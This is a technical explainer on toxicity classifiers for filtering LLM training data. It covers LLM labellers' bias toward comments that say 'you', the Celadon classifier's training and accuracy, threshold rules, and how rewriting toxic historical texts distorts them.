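Haiku flagged 12% of harmless comments without "you" or related words such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more. The rate for a single human rater, judged against the majority of the others, rose only from 6% to 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

Yue and Vance checked whether comments that say "you" a lot were flagged more often because they were longer or ruder. The pattern held among comments of similar length, and among comments in which no rater had found anything toxic or insulting. They then changed only the pronouns and found that the word itself caused some of the flags. In a sample of clearly harmless comments deep in reply threads, replacing "you" with "they" cut the share Haiku flagged from 28% to 20%. In another sample, replacing "they" with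 "you" raised the share from 10% to 15%.

This bias can create a false trend. "You" appears in 23% of harmless comments that start a thread and in 61% of those six or more replies down. Toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points per level of reply according to the human labels, but rose by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. Rewriting every "you" in a 5% sample of the articles removed two thirds of the false rise.

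Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic enlarged the false rise, as did letting the model reason at length before answering. Adding eight worked examples brought its labels slightly closer to the human ones overall but also enlarged the false rise, so Arnett and colleagues' decision to leave examples out of their prompt looks sensible.

Yue and Vance's seven language models included Llama 3.1 8B, which labelled ToxicCommons. When they set it to flag as many comments as the human raters did, it flagged harmless comments with four or more uses of "you" 5.0 times as often as those without the word. Across the seven models, this ratio ranged from 3.3 to 5.1.

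These are modern news comments, whereas ToxicCommons consists mostly of historical books and newspapers. The same error could affect sermons, letters, advertisements and dialogue in novels, which often address someone as "you", but the study doesn't test this. Arnett and colleagues ask about prejudice and violence rather than rudeness in their prompt, which probably reduces the bias. Haiku flagged harmless Reddit posts containing "you" 24 percentage points more often than harmless posts without it when asked about toxicity, but only 3 points more often when asked about hate speech.

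### Why high agreement can hide the error

Researchers usually test an LLM annotator by measuring how often it agrees with people. Raw agreement is misleading when most texts are harmless, because a program that never flags anything will agree with people most of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of texts on which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own flag rate but flagged texts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The imaginary filter described earlier flagged 160 toxic and 490 harmless paragraphs out of 10,000 and missed 40 toxic ones. It was right on 94.7% of paragraphs, but flagging at random at the same rate would be right on 91.8%, so its kappa is about 0.36. Fleiss' kappa is a related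 measure for larger groups of raters. Its median was 0.10 when Kumar and colleagues' raters judged the kind of harm.

Kappa depends only on the number of each kind of error. The filter's 490 false positives could be spread evenly through the corpus or could all be in letters that address the reader as "you". Kappa would be 0.36 either way, but in the second case a developer would wrongly conclude that letters are unusually toxic.

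Yue and Vance prove that this problem persists even at high agreement. On their news comments, a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 and the right flag rate could produce any trend from a fall of 1.30 points per reply level to a rise of 1.65. Those are the extremes, and real labellers with higher kappas usually distorted the trend less. But the language models' kappas were only 0.10 to 0.33, compared with 0.43 for a single human rater. When all seven models flagged as many comments as people did, the two Claude models agreed best with the human labels but distorted the trend most.

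### Correcting machine labels with a human sample

The usual correction measures a labeller's overall error rates and adjusts the result to match. This assumes that errors are equally common everywhere, and for Haiku it more than doubled the false rise, to 2.02 points per level. Yue and Vance instead use the machine labels as a first guess and have people check a sample chosen by known probabilities. For a simple count of toxic texts, the estimate is:

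estimated total = Σ *p*ᵢ + Σ (*z*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) / *π*ᵢ

The first sum adds the machine's prediction *p*ᵢ for every text. The second covers only the texts that people checked, where *z*ᵢ is the human label (1 for toxic, 0 for harmless) and *π*ᵢ is the probability that the text was sampled. Dividing by *π*ᵢ lets each checked text represent similar ones that nobody checked.

The imaginary filter flagged 650 paragraphs, although only 200 were toxic. If people checked a random tenth of the corpus, they would typically find 49 false positives and 4 missed toxic paragraphs, so the filter's count for that tenth would be 45 too high. Dividing 45 by 0.1 gives an estimated overcount of 450 for the whole corpus, and subtracting that from 650 gives 200, the true number. An estimate from a real sample would be off by some margin, which poor machine labels would widen, but over repeated random samples these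 errors would average out to zero however bad the labels were.

Yue and Vance's method, Threadsafe, selects comments for human labelling instead of spreading the sample evenly. It starts with a small pilot sample, uses it to predict the remaining human labels, and then selects more comments in four rounds, favouring those that have a large effect on the trend and whose labels are hard to predict. In simulations, about 1,000 human labels were typically enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend, while 250 were not. Even 8,000 could not distinguish the slight fall in the human labels from no trend.

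A developer could use the same approach to estimate how much toxic text each ToxicCommons collection contains, with perhaps a few thousand human labels in each language. This would not fix Celadon, because the method corrects totals and trends but leaves the individual training labels unchanged. The corrected estimates also depend on which human judgement the developer uses. In the news comments, a reply to a toxic comment was 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to a harmless one when all the raters voted, but only 1.63 times as likely when a single rater decided.

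## How the classifier is trained and how its accuracy is measured

Labeling all of Common Corpus with Llama would have cost Arnett and colleagues too much. Celadon labels 100,000 samples in 5 minutes, about 41 times faster than Llama, which took 3.4 hours on the same kind of chip. The corpus contains about two trillion tokens (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, *Common Corpus*, 2025). If each sample held 512 tokens, scoring the whole corpus on one chip would take about four and a half months with Celadon and 15 years with Llama.

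Celadon is therefore a small model that imitates a large one, an approach that researchers call distillation.

### From paragraph to levels

A tokenizer first splits the 1890 newspaper paragraph about the dock workers' brawl into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 128,100 words and word fragments. It keeps the first 512 tokens, roughly 375 words of clean English, and drops the rest. The paper gives the limit as 512 characters, but in the released files the limit is set in tokens.

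The length limit also depends on how a developer runs the model. The sample code on PleIAs' model page truncates long texts, but tcapelle's contribution to the released code, *Package model correctly*, added a shortcut that leaves them whole. With the shortcut, Celadon scores texts longer than any in its training. A developer using the sample code and one using the shortcut could therefore get different toxicity levels for the same page.

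The tokens then go through an encoder, a network that turns each token into a list of numbers representing its meaning in context. Celadon uses DeBERTa-v3-small, which Microsoft had already trained on general text. Each of its six layers adjusts a token's numbers based on the tokens around it, so "Irish" gets different numbers in "Irish linen" and in "the Irish, as usual". After the last layer, Celadon uses only the 768 numbers for a marker that the tokenizer puts at the start of every text.

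Five small output layers, one per category, each turn those 768 numbers into four scores, one for each level from 0 to 3. PleIAs' configuration file sets the number of output layers, and the released code sets the number of scores. Each output layer has only 3,076 of the model's roughly 140 million parameters, and the five categories share all the parameters outside these layers.

A formula called softmax converts the four scores *z* into probabilities:

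*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose the violence layer gives the brawl paragraph scores of 1.8, 2.0, 1.2 and −1.0 for levels 0 to 3. The probabilities are 35%, 43%, 19% and 2%, and Celadon returns the most probable level, 1. If the first two scores were swapped, it would return 0, even though levels 1 to 3 would have a combined probability of 57%. The sample code prints only the level, so a developer who wants to know how close the decision was has to save the four scores.

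Celadon's code treats the four levels as separate classes, so the model has to learn from the examples that level 2 is closer to 3 than to 0. Weights & Biases' *Toxicity Scorer*, the documentation for a tool that includes Celadon, instead describes the model as "ordinal regression", a method that takes the order of the levels into account.

### The training set

Most of Llama's labels were 0, so Arnett and colleagues kept the samples with a total score of 1 or more and an equal number that scored 0. They trained Celadon on 640,808 samples, used another 133,298 to check it during training, and held back 133,298 for the final test.

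| Category | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and origin | 93.4% | 2.1% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Gender and sexuality | 92.7% | 4.6% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Religion | 87.8% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| Ability | 97.9% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Violence and abuse | 63.8% | 21.0% | 10.7% | 4.6% |

Level 0 is still the most common score in every category, because most toxic samples score above 0 in only one category, usually violence. If half of the training samples are toxic, as the rule implies, nearly three quarters of the toxic ones score above 0 for violence.

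The rarest class, level 3 for ability, has 325 training samples. One of the two examples the developers print is in present-day English and may be another text written by a language model.

### How rebalancing inflates scores

A classifier learns both what each class looks like and how common it is in the training set. When a paragraph is ambiguous, the classifier is more likely to choose a class that was common in training. Reducing the number of harmless samples therefore makes Celadon more likely to give a level above 0.

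The odds shift in the same way as with Perspective's half-toxic test set. Let *π* be the share of toxic texts in the corpus that a developer wants to score, and *π*ₜ their share in the training set. Then:

true odds = model's odds × [*π* / (1 − *π*)] ÷ [*π*ₜ / (1 − *π*ₜ)]

Celadon's three sets contain 907,404 samples, about half of them toxic by Llama's labels. If the developers kept every toxic sample, about 23% of the original two million were toxic. With *π* at 0.23 and *π*ₜ at 0.5, the model's odds need to be multiplied by 0.3. A text to which the model assigns a 50% probability of toxicity therefore has only a 23% chance of being toxic, and the assigned probability must reach 77% for the true chance to be even. In a corpus where 2% of texts are toxic, it must reach 98% for an even chance.

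This calculation assumes that the proportion of toxic texts has changed but that toxic and harmless texts each look the same in both places. It also treats toxicity as a single yes/no label, although each of Celadon's five categories has its own proportions. The error is still in the same direction, and Celadon does not correct for it.

The test results give a rough idea of the inflation for violence. Celadon gave a score above 0 to 89.8% of the samples that Llama scored above 0, and to 15.6% of those that Llama scored 0. The test set is also rebalanced, so the totals are similar, with 43% of samples above 0 according to Celadon and 37% according to Llama. But if Llama scored only 5% of an ordinary corpus above 0, Celadon would score about 19% above 0 at the same error rates (0.05 × 89.8% + 0.95 × 15.6%).

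The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the test set has an unusually large share of samples that contain no violence but are toxic in some other way. These are presumably harder to grade than harmless text such as a shipping notice.

Rebalancing was still reasonable, because without it about 77% of the training samples would have been harmless in every category. Arnett and colleagues also chose not to balance the levels completely, because the training set would then have looked nothing like Common Corpus. A developer who keeps the four scores can apply the correction afterwards, given an estimate of how common each level is in the corpus.

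### The loss and its weights

Training consists of showing the model a sample, measuring how wrong its probabilities are, and adjusting the network slightly to make them less wrong. The measure of error is called the loss. Celadon's is a weighted cross-entropy, calculated separately for each category:

*L* = −Σᵢ *w*ᵢ *y*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the model's probability for level *i*, *w*ᵢ is the weight of that level, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for the level Llama chose and 0 otherwise. Only the term for Llama's level is nonzero, so the loss is that level's weight times −log of the probability the model gave it. If Llama graded the brawl paragraph 1 for violence, which the model gave a probability of 43%, the loss is 0.84 times the weight of level 1. If Llama graded it 3, which the model gave 2%, the loss is 3.84 times the weight of level 3.

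Because the levels are separate classes, the loss doesn't take into account how far a wrong prediction is from the correct level. When Llama's label is 3, the loss depends only on the probability the classifier gives to level 3, regardless of whether the rest went to level 2 or level 0.

Arnett and colleagues update the weights during training, using a confusion matrix, which is a table that counts how often the model gave each level to samples with each true level. For level *i*, they add up the samples of that level that the model graded differently and the samples of other levels that it wrongly put there. With *E*ᵢ for this total and *C* for the number of levels, the weight is:

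*w*ᵢ = *C* × log(1 + *E*ᵢ) / Σₖ log(1 + *E*ₖ)

The following matrix is invented and covers 1,000 samples in one category.

| Llama's level | Celadon: 0 | Celadon: 1 | Celadon: 2 | Celadon: 3 | Errors *E* | log(1 + *E*) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 880 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 47 | 3.87 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 20 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 45 | 3.83 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 19 | 1 | 23 | 3.18 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 2.08 | 0.64 |

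For level 3, the model missed six of the ten samples and wrongly gave a 3 to one other, which makes seven errors. The four logarithms add up to 12.96, so the weight is 4 × 2.08 / 12.96, or 0.64.

Developers usually give rare classes more weight so that the model learns to recognize them. Weighting by the inverse of frequency, a common method, would make a level 3 sample here count 90 times as much as a level 0 sample. Arnett and colleagues' formula makes it count about half as much as a level 0 sample, even though the model does worst on level 3. This happens because a rare class usually can't produce many errors in total.

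The formula gives a similar result when applied to Celadon's actual test results. For ability, the weights for levels 0 to 3 are 1.23, 1.21, 0.98 and 0.58. For violence, where the severe levels are more common, the weights range only from 0.88 to 1.07, and level 3 again has the lowest. The weights used in training came from other matrices, but they probably followed the same pattern. If so, the weighting did not help Celadon recognise the worst texts, and any help came from the rebalancing.

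### The test results

Accuracy is the share of samples to which Celadon gave the same level as Llama. Arnett and colleagues call their high accuracy figures misleading, for the same reason that raw agreement is, and add a "weighted accuracy". They don't give a formula, but in every category it equals the average of the recalls for the four levels. The recall for a level is the share of samples at that level that Celadon graded correctly. A program that always assigns level 0 has a recall of 100% for level 0 and 0% for the other three, so its weighted accuracy is 25%.

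The captions of all five result tables in the paper refer to race and origin. The confusion matrices in its appendix are labeled correctly, and recalculating the results from them shows that the tables follow the usual order of the categories.

| Category | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering 0 | Weighted accuracy | Level 3 samples | Share of these graded 3 | Share of these graded 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
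| Race and origin | 95.1% | 92.0% | 73.4% | 2,565 | 64% | 21% |
| Gender and sexuality | 95.5% | 93.3% | 71.4% | 266 | 57% | 11% |
| Religion | 93.1% | 89.9% | 72.9% | 1,610 | 61% | 12% |
| Ability | 98.5% | 98.0% | 69.7% | 76 | 64% | 24% |
| Violence and abuse | 79.9% | 62.6% | 74.5% | 6,118 | 69% | 4% |

Ability has the highest accuracy and the lowest weighted accuracy. On ability, Celadon beats a program that always answers 0 by only half a percentage point, and it misses 38% of the samples that Llama scored above 0. Violence has by far the lowest accuracy, but it is also the category where Celadon improves most on always answering 0, so the developers are right to consider it Celadon's best category.

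Weighted accuracy also has a weakness, because every level counts for a quarter of the result, however few samples it has. For ability, one level has only 76 texts. Celadon graded 49 of them correctly, but the true rate could easily be 11 points higher or lower. That alone could move the weighted accuracy by almost 3 points, so the gap between ability and gender means little.

The last column of the table matters most for a filter. Arnett and colleagues use Celadon to select texts for a language model to examine more closely, so that model can correct a false alarm but never receives a text that Celadon passed as harmless. About one in five of the samples with Llama's highest grade for race and origin got a 0 from Celadon in that category. Celadon may still have flagged some of them with a high score in another category.

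The developers also write that Celadon's most common mistake is to score one level too low, and that it doesn't often score too high. For race and origin, the most common mistake on level 3 samples is a score of 0. But in every category except ability, Celadon scored above Llama's level more often than below it. For violence, it scored above 17,402 times and below 9,364 times.

### Agreement with Llama is not accuracy

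The "true" levels in this test are Llama's labels. If Llama gives a harmless crime report a 3, Celadon is marked correct for also giving it a 3 and wrong for giving it a 0.

The results therefore put only loose limits on how well Celadon agrees with people. Suppose Llama matches careful human raters on 80% of samples for violence, and Celadon matches Llama on 80%. Celadon's agreement with the raters could be as low as 60%, if it differs from Llama only on samples where Llama matches the raters. It could also reach 100%, but Celadon would need a lot of luck to differ from Llama only where Llama is wrong and pick the human level each time. Arnett and colleagues recognise that both Llama and Celadon can exaggerate scores, and they chose lenient thresholds for that reason.

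Accuracy measured against human labels would also have a ceiling. For *ToxiFrench* (2025), a dataset of French online comments, two annotators labelled the same 500 comments and agreed on 90%. When the main annotator relabelled the comments later, 97–98% of the labels matched the earlier ones. The researchers conclude that no classifier can be expected to do much better than 90% on their data. Celadon exceeds 90% in four categories, which is possible because most of the labels it is tested against are 0 and a single model supplied them all.

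The test also covers only text like that in ToxicCommons. Langlais and colleagues, several of whom worked on Celadon, warn that the classifier may not generalise to web text.

### Other designs

Some developers use much simpler classifiers. The two in *Dolma* (2024) use fastText, which looks up a list of numbers for each word, averages the lists and feeds the average into a single output layer. It has no encoder to interpret each word in context, so it runs quickly on ordinary processors. But it largely ignores word order, so "the Turks attacked the Greeks" and "the Greeks attacked the Turks" produce almost the same average.

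Dolma's developers trained both classifiers on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, which carry labels such as "threat", "insult" and "obscene". The "hate" classifier treats a comment as toxic if it has any label other than "obscene". The "NSFW" ("not safe for work") classifier treats a comment as toxic if it is labelled "obscene", so it learned from rude quarrels between editors, not from pornography. Each classifier gives a single score, with no levels of severity. Other developers still use the pair, including those of *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an 8-terabyte collection of openly licensed text.

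Parmar and colleagues at NVIDIA wanted a substitute for Perspective because its request limits were too low for scoring billions of web pages. They trained a larger version of Celadon's encoder for one pass over 320,000 comments from two of the Jigsaw competitions. They didn't use Perspective's scores in training, but the classifier's scores had a correlation of 0.8 with Perspective's on 50,000 web documents.

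They also compared its scores with people's toxicity ratings of 500 documents. Its AUC was 0.83 and Perspective's was 0.85, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of that size. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Unlike accuracy, it doesn't rise when most texts are harmless, and a program that gives every text the same score gets 0.5. The test is small, but Arnett and colleagues report nothing comparable for Celadon.

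*Apertus* (2025), which describes an open Swiss language model, reuses PleIAs' labels but not Celadon. It runs each text through XLM-RoBERTa, an existing encoder for about 100 languages, and trains a separate two-layer network for each language on the encoder's output, with six passes over the labels. The networks give a yes/no toxicity score, and *Apertus* removes the 5% of documents that score highest.

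Networks this small take little compute to train, and adding a language doesn't affect the others. Scoring doesn't necessarily take less compute than with Celadon, because every document still has to go through XLM-RoBERTa, which has at least twice as many layers as Celadon's encoder. It does save compute if a developer stores the encoder's output and reuses it for other filters. XLM-RoBERTa also has the advantage of being trained on multilingual text, whereas Celadon grades nine languages with DeBERTa-v3-small, which Microsoft trained on English.

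## Where to set the threshold for non-toxic text

Celadon gives each text five levels, and a developer needs a rule for turning them into a decision. Arnett and colleagues published one with the model, and Weights & Biases, whose scoring tool includes Celadon, published a much stricter one. To choose between them, a developer needs to know how common toxic text is in the corpus and what will happen to flagged texts.

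### Celadon's three bands

Arnett and colleagues sort texts by total score, with an exception for a lone level 3.

| Band | Rule | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No toxicity | Total of 0 to 3, with no level above 2 | Keep the text unchanged |
| Mild toxicity | Total of 4 to 6, or a total of 3 from a single level 3 | Add a generated content warning |
| Toxic content | Total of 7 or more | Have a language model rewrite the text |

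The developers made the rule lenient to allow for exaggerated scores from Llama and Celadon and to preserve the historical character of the texts. They consider overcorrection almost as harmful as undercorrection, so a single score of 2 has no consequences. The thresholds reflect their judgement about their own corpus, and they expect other developers to change them.

The rule seems lenient when applied to the 17 newspaper passages that people graded. If the merged category for race and origin takes the higher of the two original scores, 14 passages fall in the lowest band, three in the middle band and none in the highest. One of the 14 is a scene from a story in which a man threatens a Black man and calls him a "hog". It scored 2 for race and 1 for violence, so it would enter the corpus without a warning.

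The top band is hard to reach because it requires a total of 7, which takes at least three categories with a maximum of 3 points each. A pamphlet calling for the murder of a religious minority could score 3 for religion, 3 for violence and nothing else, and it would count as mild. A text with a 2 in three categories and a 1 in a fourth would count as toxic, although it doesn't openly promote anything. Merging race and origin into one category also made 7 harder to reach for racist texts, which could previously score 3 in each. According to PleIAs, only about 1% of the data was rewritten.

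### Content warnings

Llama 3.1 writes the warning, which appears before the text during training. The developers hope that a model trained this way will learn to reason about harmful content. They translated Llama's prompt into each language of the corpus, because otherwise Llama might have written all its warnings in English.

The prompt has Llama explain why the text could upset readers, but also allows it to answer that the text wouldn't. In one published example, the text is an Italian fable in which an old man throws stones at a youth who is stealing his fruit. Llama's answer begins with "None", and Arnett and colleagues keep such answers in the training data. A false positive therefore does little damage at this stage, apart from the compute used to run Llama.

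The developers' descriptions conflict on whether Llama receives the categories that Celadon flagged. In the paper, they say they withhold the categories to avoid influencing Llama's answer. Yet in their published prompt, they tell Llama to expect them, and PleIAs describes the warnings as based on them. This matters because telling a model that a text shows religious bias probably makes it more likely to find some.

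Maini and colleagues use a simpler warning. They insert a special marker at random positions in every passage that their classifier labels unsafe, until the markers make up 5% of its length, without explaining why the passage was flagged. When the trained model generates text, a developer can use a search procedure to avoid continuations in which the marker is likely to appear. This step doesn't correct false positives, so a harmless passage that the classifier mislabeled gets the same markers as a hateful one.

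### What rewriting does to a historical source

For the most toxic texts, Arnett and colleagues ask a language model to "mask the problematic nature" of the text while staying close to its style, tone and content. The model can do both if the problem is one offensive word in a report about something else, but not if the text is about race, as both of their published examples are.

The first is a newspaper item from about 1890 on John Langston, a Black candidate contesting a seat in Congress. The original mocks the government for its skill at "disposing of" Black people in a way that pleases white Republicans, and it uses a slur. The rewritten version turns this accusation of racism into praise for the government's skill at "addressing the concerns of African American leaders". It also omits that Langston was Black, and says his opponents "mishandled" votes where the original says they "stole"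 them. The model's list of edits includes the changes to the votes and the slur, but not the reversal.

The second example, the passage about labour in the American South, describes how Black people did all the manual work while white people refused to do any. The rewritten version replaces "whites" and "blacks" with "wealthy landowners" and "laborers", which turns a racial division into one of class. It also makes the passage absurd, because the wealthy landowners now refuse to work even when "poverty stares them in the face". The human annotators had noted that the original was critical of the system.

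If the developers had applied their own rule to the human scores, the Langston item, with a total of 3, would have received only a warning, and the labour passage, with a total of 2, would have received no treatment. Celadon may have scored the passages higher, or the developers may have picked them only to illustrate the prompt.

Arnett and colleagues report that when a text contains only a toxic belief, the model rewrites all of it "in an anti-toxic manner". The result may be good training material, but it is no longer a historical source. Langlais and colleagues record the year of each document in Common Corpus so that others can train models on the language of a given period. Such a model would learn from the rewritten texts that newspapers from 1890 read like modern ones. Developers could reduce this problem by marking rewritten texts as synthetic and keeping the originals available.

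### A stricter rule for the same model

Weights & Biases flags a text if any level is 2 or more, or if the total is 5 or more. The table compares the two rules, with levels in the order race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, ability, and violence.

| Levels | Total | Band under the developers' rule | Flagged at level 2 or total 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0,0,2) | 2 | No toxicity | Yes |
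| (2,0,0,0,1) | 3 | No toxicity | Yes |
| (0,0,0,0,3) | 3 | Mild toxicity | Yes |
| (1,1,1,1,0) | 4 | Mild toxicity | No |
| (1,1,1,1,1) | 5 | Mild toxicity | Yes |
| (0,0,3,0,3) | 6 | Mild toxicity | Yes |
| (2,2,2,1,0) | 7 | Toxic content | Yes |
| (3,0,3,0,1) | 7 | Toxic content | Yes |

The stricter rule, from Weights & Biases, flags six of the 17 newspaper passages, twice as many as Arnett and colleagues would treat in any way. It misses only one kind of text that Arnett and colleagues would treat, a text that scores 1 in four categories and 0 in the fifth. The second half of the stricter rule, which flags totals of 5 or more, has almost no effect. It adds only texts that score 1 in all five categories, because any other text with that total scores at least 2 in some category.

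Weights & Biases describes the original defaults as 3 and 7, meaning that a text is flagged if any level reaches 3 or the total reaches 7. This simplifies the developers' rule, in which those two numbers belong to different bands. The company says it lowered them to 2 and 5 "to decrease false positives and improve recall". Lowering the thresholds can improve recall, but it can't decrease false positives, because the new rule still flags every harmless text that the old one flagged. Perhaps the company meant false negatives.

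The company's choice may still be right for its own users. It tested Celadon on comments by Wikipedia editors and on a test set for OpenAI's moderation service, and chose the thresholds for their balance of recall, F1 and accuracy. Those results don't indicate how well the thresholds would work on old newspapers.

### Sums and maximums

A sum rule adds up the levels, whereas a maximum rule uses only the highest one. Most other developers prefer a maximum rule. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026), a study of a working chatbot system, treats a text as harmful if Microsoft's service rates any category medium or high. *DataComp* (2023), a collection of images with captions, drops a caption if any of Detoxify's category scores exceeds 0.1.

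Adding up the category scores can be useful because several small problems may amount to a large one, as when a text sneers at women, foreigners and disabled people in turn. But a sum relies on the steps between levels being equal and on each category deserving the same weight, and it can count one problem twice. A threat against women may score for both gender and violence, while an equally serious threat against a neighbour scores only for violence.

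A maximum rule needs only the order of the levels, and a serious problem in one category is enough to trigger it. Its weakness is that each added category is another chance for a false positive. The confusion matrices that Arnett and colleagues publish allow a rough estimate. Among test samples that Llama graded 0 or 1 in a category, Celadon gave a 2 or 3 to the following shares:

| Category | Share wrongly graded 2 or 3 |
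|---|---|
| Race and origin | 1.4% |
| Gender and sexuality | 0.8% |
| Religion | 2.1% |
| Ability | 0.1% |
| Violence and abuse | 5.0% |

A maximum rule with a threshold of 2 would wrongly flag about 5% of texts if the errors in different categories always fell on the same texts, and between 9% and 10% if they never did. Half of these errors are in the violence category, where Llama's labels are also least trustworthy. A developer could therefore set the threshold at 3 for violence and 2 for the other categories, which would remove many false positives without letting more racist or sexist text through. The Weights & Biases tool uses a single threshold for all categories, so this would require a small change to its code.

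### Removing a fixed share

A percentile threshold fixes the share of text to remove rather than a cutoff score. *Apertus* applies one to web text, removing the 5% of documents with the highest predicted toxicity in each of nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese.

The advantage of removing the highest-scoring 5% of text in each language is that scores don't have to be comparable between languages. A score of 0.7 from the Polish classifier may not mean the same as 0.7 from the French one, but the top 5% is well defined in both. The developers also know in advance how much text they will lose.

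Suppose developers remove the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each language, without knowing how much of the text is toxic. If 1% of documents are toxic in one language and 10% in another, and both classifiers rank every toxic document above every harmless one, the filter removes all the toxic documents in the first language, along with four harmless ones for each. In the second language, it removes only toxic documents but leaves half of them in the corpus. Real classifiers make mistakes, so the results would be worse in both languages. The filter would remove 5% of documents even from a corpus with no toxic text.

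The ranking doesn't reflect severity either. In training, *Apertus* counts every sample with a total score above 0 as toxic, so its classifiers estimate how likely a text is to contain any toxicity. A news story with obvious but mild violence can rank above veiled hate propaganda.

The filter covers less text than "5% per language" suggests, because the developers exempted code, mathematics and two sets of educational web pages. They reasoned that earlier filters had already selected these strictly. One of the exempt sets, FineWeb-Edu, supplied the English web text for the first 5 trillion of the larger model's 15 trillion training tokens.

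*FineWeb2* (2025), which describes the multilingual web corpus that *Apertus* draws on, compares several ways to set thresholds across languages for general quality filters, not toxicity classifiers. One method removes the same share of text in every language as the threshold used for English removes there. Another removes exactly 10% of a reference corpus. A third places the threshold the same number of standard deviations from the average score as in English. The developers trained 207 small models to compare these and other options, and excluded any setting that removed more than 75% of the text or none at all. A similar comparison for toxicity would also need human labels in each language, because a model's benchmark scores don't measure whether the removed text was toxic.

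### Cutting at a score

*Dolma* uses a fixed classifier score as its threshold. Its developers ran their "hate" and "NSFW" classifiers on each sentence and removed sentences that scored above the threshold. Of the two thresholds they tried, 0.4 removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text, and 0.0004 removed between 29.1% and 34.9%.

The second value is so precise because the scores cluster near 0 and near 1. The developers chose 0.0004 to remove any sentence that the classifiers rated even slightly toxic, and 0.4 to limit how much text they lost. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000, but the amounts removed differ only by a factor of about five.

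They kept the threshold at 0.4, although models trained on the more strictly filtered text generally did better on benchmarks. Their target was 2 to 3 trillion tokens, and their filters for quality, toxicity and duplicates removed mostly different text, so each filter added to the total loss. They therefore based the threshold on how much text they had collected rather than how much toxicity they considered acceptable. They planned to collect more text in future versions and filter it more strictly.

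*Olmo 3* (2025), on a newer model from the same project, describes removing spam and adult sites with an expanded blocklist, then sorting web pages into 20 grades of quality and 24 topics, one of which is adult content. The main account of these steps doesn't mention a toxicity threshold.

The same threshold can be strict for one classifier and lenient for another. *The Common Pile v0.1* applies Dolma's classifiers to its web pages with a threshold of 0.1, which is stricter than Dolma's 0.4. It sets no toxicity threshold for some other sources, such as scientific papers. *DataComp* also uses 0.1, but with Detoxify, whose scores have a different distribution. Some sexual captions still scored below 0.1, but lowering the threshold further produced many more false positives.

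A developer can also use two thresholds. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a tool for preparing the data used to tune models after pretraining, accepts a text if its highest Detoxify score is below 0.1 and rejects it if the score is above 0.5. A language model can judge the texts in between, so the extra computing time is used only on uncertain cases. For clinical, legal or social-science text, its developers suggest raising the lower threshold to 0.2, because such text often discusses sensitive subjects harmlessly and too much of it would otherwise go to the language model.

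### Why most flagged texts may be harmless

Precision follows from the prevalence *π*, the recall *R* and the false-positive rate *F*, which is the share of harmless texts that the filter flags. Out of *N* texts, *πN* are toxic and the filter flags *πRN* of them. The other (1 − *π*)*N* are harmless and it flags (1 − *π*)*FN* of those. Dividing the toxic flagged texts by all flagged texts cancels *N*:

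precision = *πR* / [*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*]

Suppose that 1% of texts are toxic, recall is 80% and the false-positive rate is 5%. Of 10,000 texts, 100 are toxic and the filter flags 80 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless texts. Of the 575 flagged texts, 80 are toxic, a precision of about 14%.

These error rates are realistic. If a violence score of 2 or 3 counts as toxic for both Llama and Celadon, Celadon has a recall of 79% and a false-positive rate of 5.0% on its test set. The false-positive rate would probably be lower in an ordinary corpus, because the test set has an unusually large share of texts that Llama graded 1. Celadon wrongly labels 12% of those texts toxic, but only 2.6% of the texts that Llama graded 0. Even with a false-positive rate of 2.6%, precision would be only 24% if 1% of texts were toxic.

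Rearranging the formula gives the highest false-positive rate that meets a precision target. For at least half of the flagged texts to be toxic, (1 − *π*)*F* must be no larger than *πR*. With a prevalence of 1% and a recall of 80%, *F* can be at most 0.8%. When toxic text is rare, reducing false positives therefore raises precision far more than finding the remaining toxic texts does. In the earlier example, raising recall from 80% to 100% would increase precision only from 14% to 17%.

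### Weighing the two errors

Low precision isn't always a reason to raise the threshold. If a missed toxic text does enough harm, it may be worth losing six harmless texts to remove one toxic text.

Let *r* be the cost of missing a toxic text divided by the cost of wrongly flagging a harmless one, and let *p* be the probability that a given text is toxic. Leaving the text alone has an expected cost of *pr*, and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Flagging is cheaper if:

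*p* > 1 / (1 + *r*)

If missing a toxic text is as bad as flagging a non-toxic one, a developer should flag texts with more than a 50% probability of being toxic. The threshold falls to 20% if a miss is four times as bad as a false positive, and rises to 80% in the reverse case. These thresholds assume that the probabilities are accurate. Celadon's are too high for an ordinary corpus because its training set was rebalanced, so a developer would have to correct them first.

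Because the scores are whole levels, there are only a few thresholds to compare. The table applies Celadon's test results for violence to 10,000 texts, 100 of which Llama would rate 2 or 3.

| Flag at | Toxic texts missed | Other texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or above | 5 | 3,358 | 3% |
| Level 2 or above | 21 | 499 | 14% |
| Level 3 | 75 | 67 | 27% |
| No filter | 100 | 0 | – |

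Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 catches 54 more toxic texts but adds 432 false positives, or eight for each extra toxic text caught. This is worthwhile only if a miss is at least eight times as bad as a false positive. Lowering it from 2 to 1 adds about 180 false positives for each extra toxic text caught, which hardly any developer would accept. If a miss is less than about three times as bad as a false positive, it is better not to filter for violence at all.

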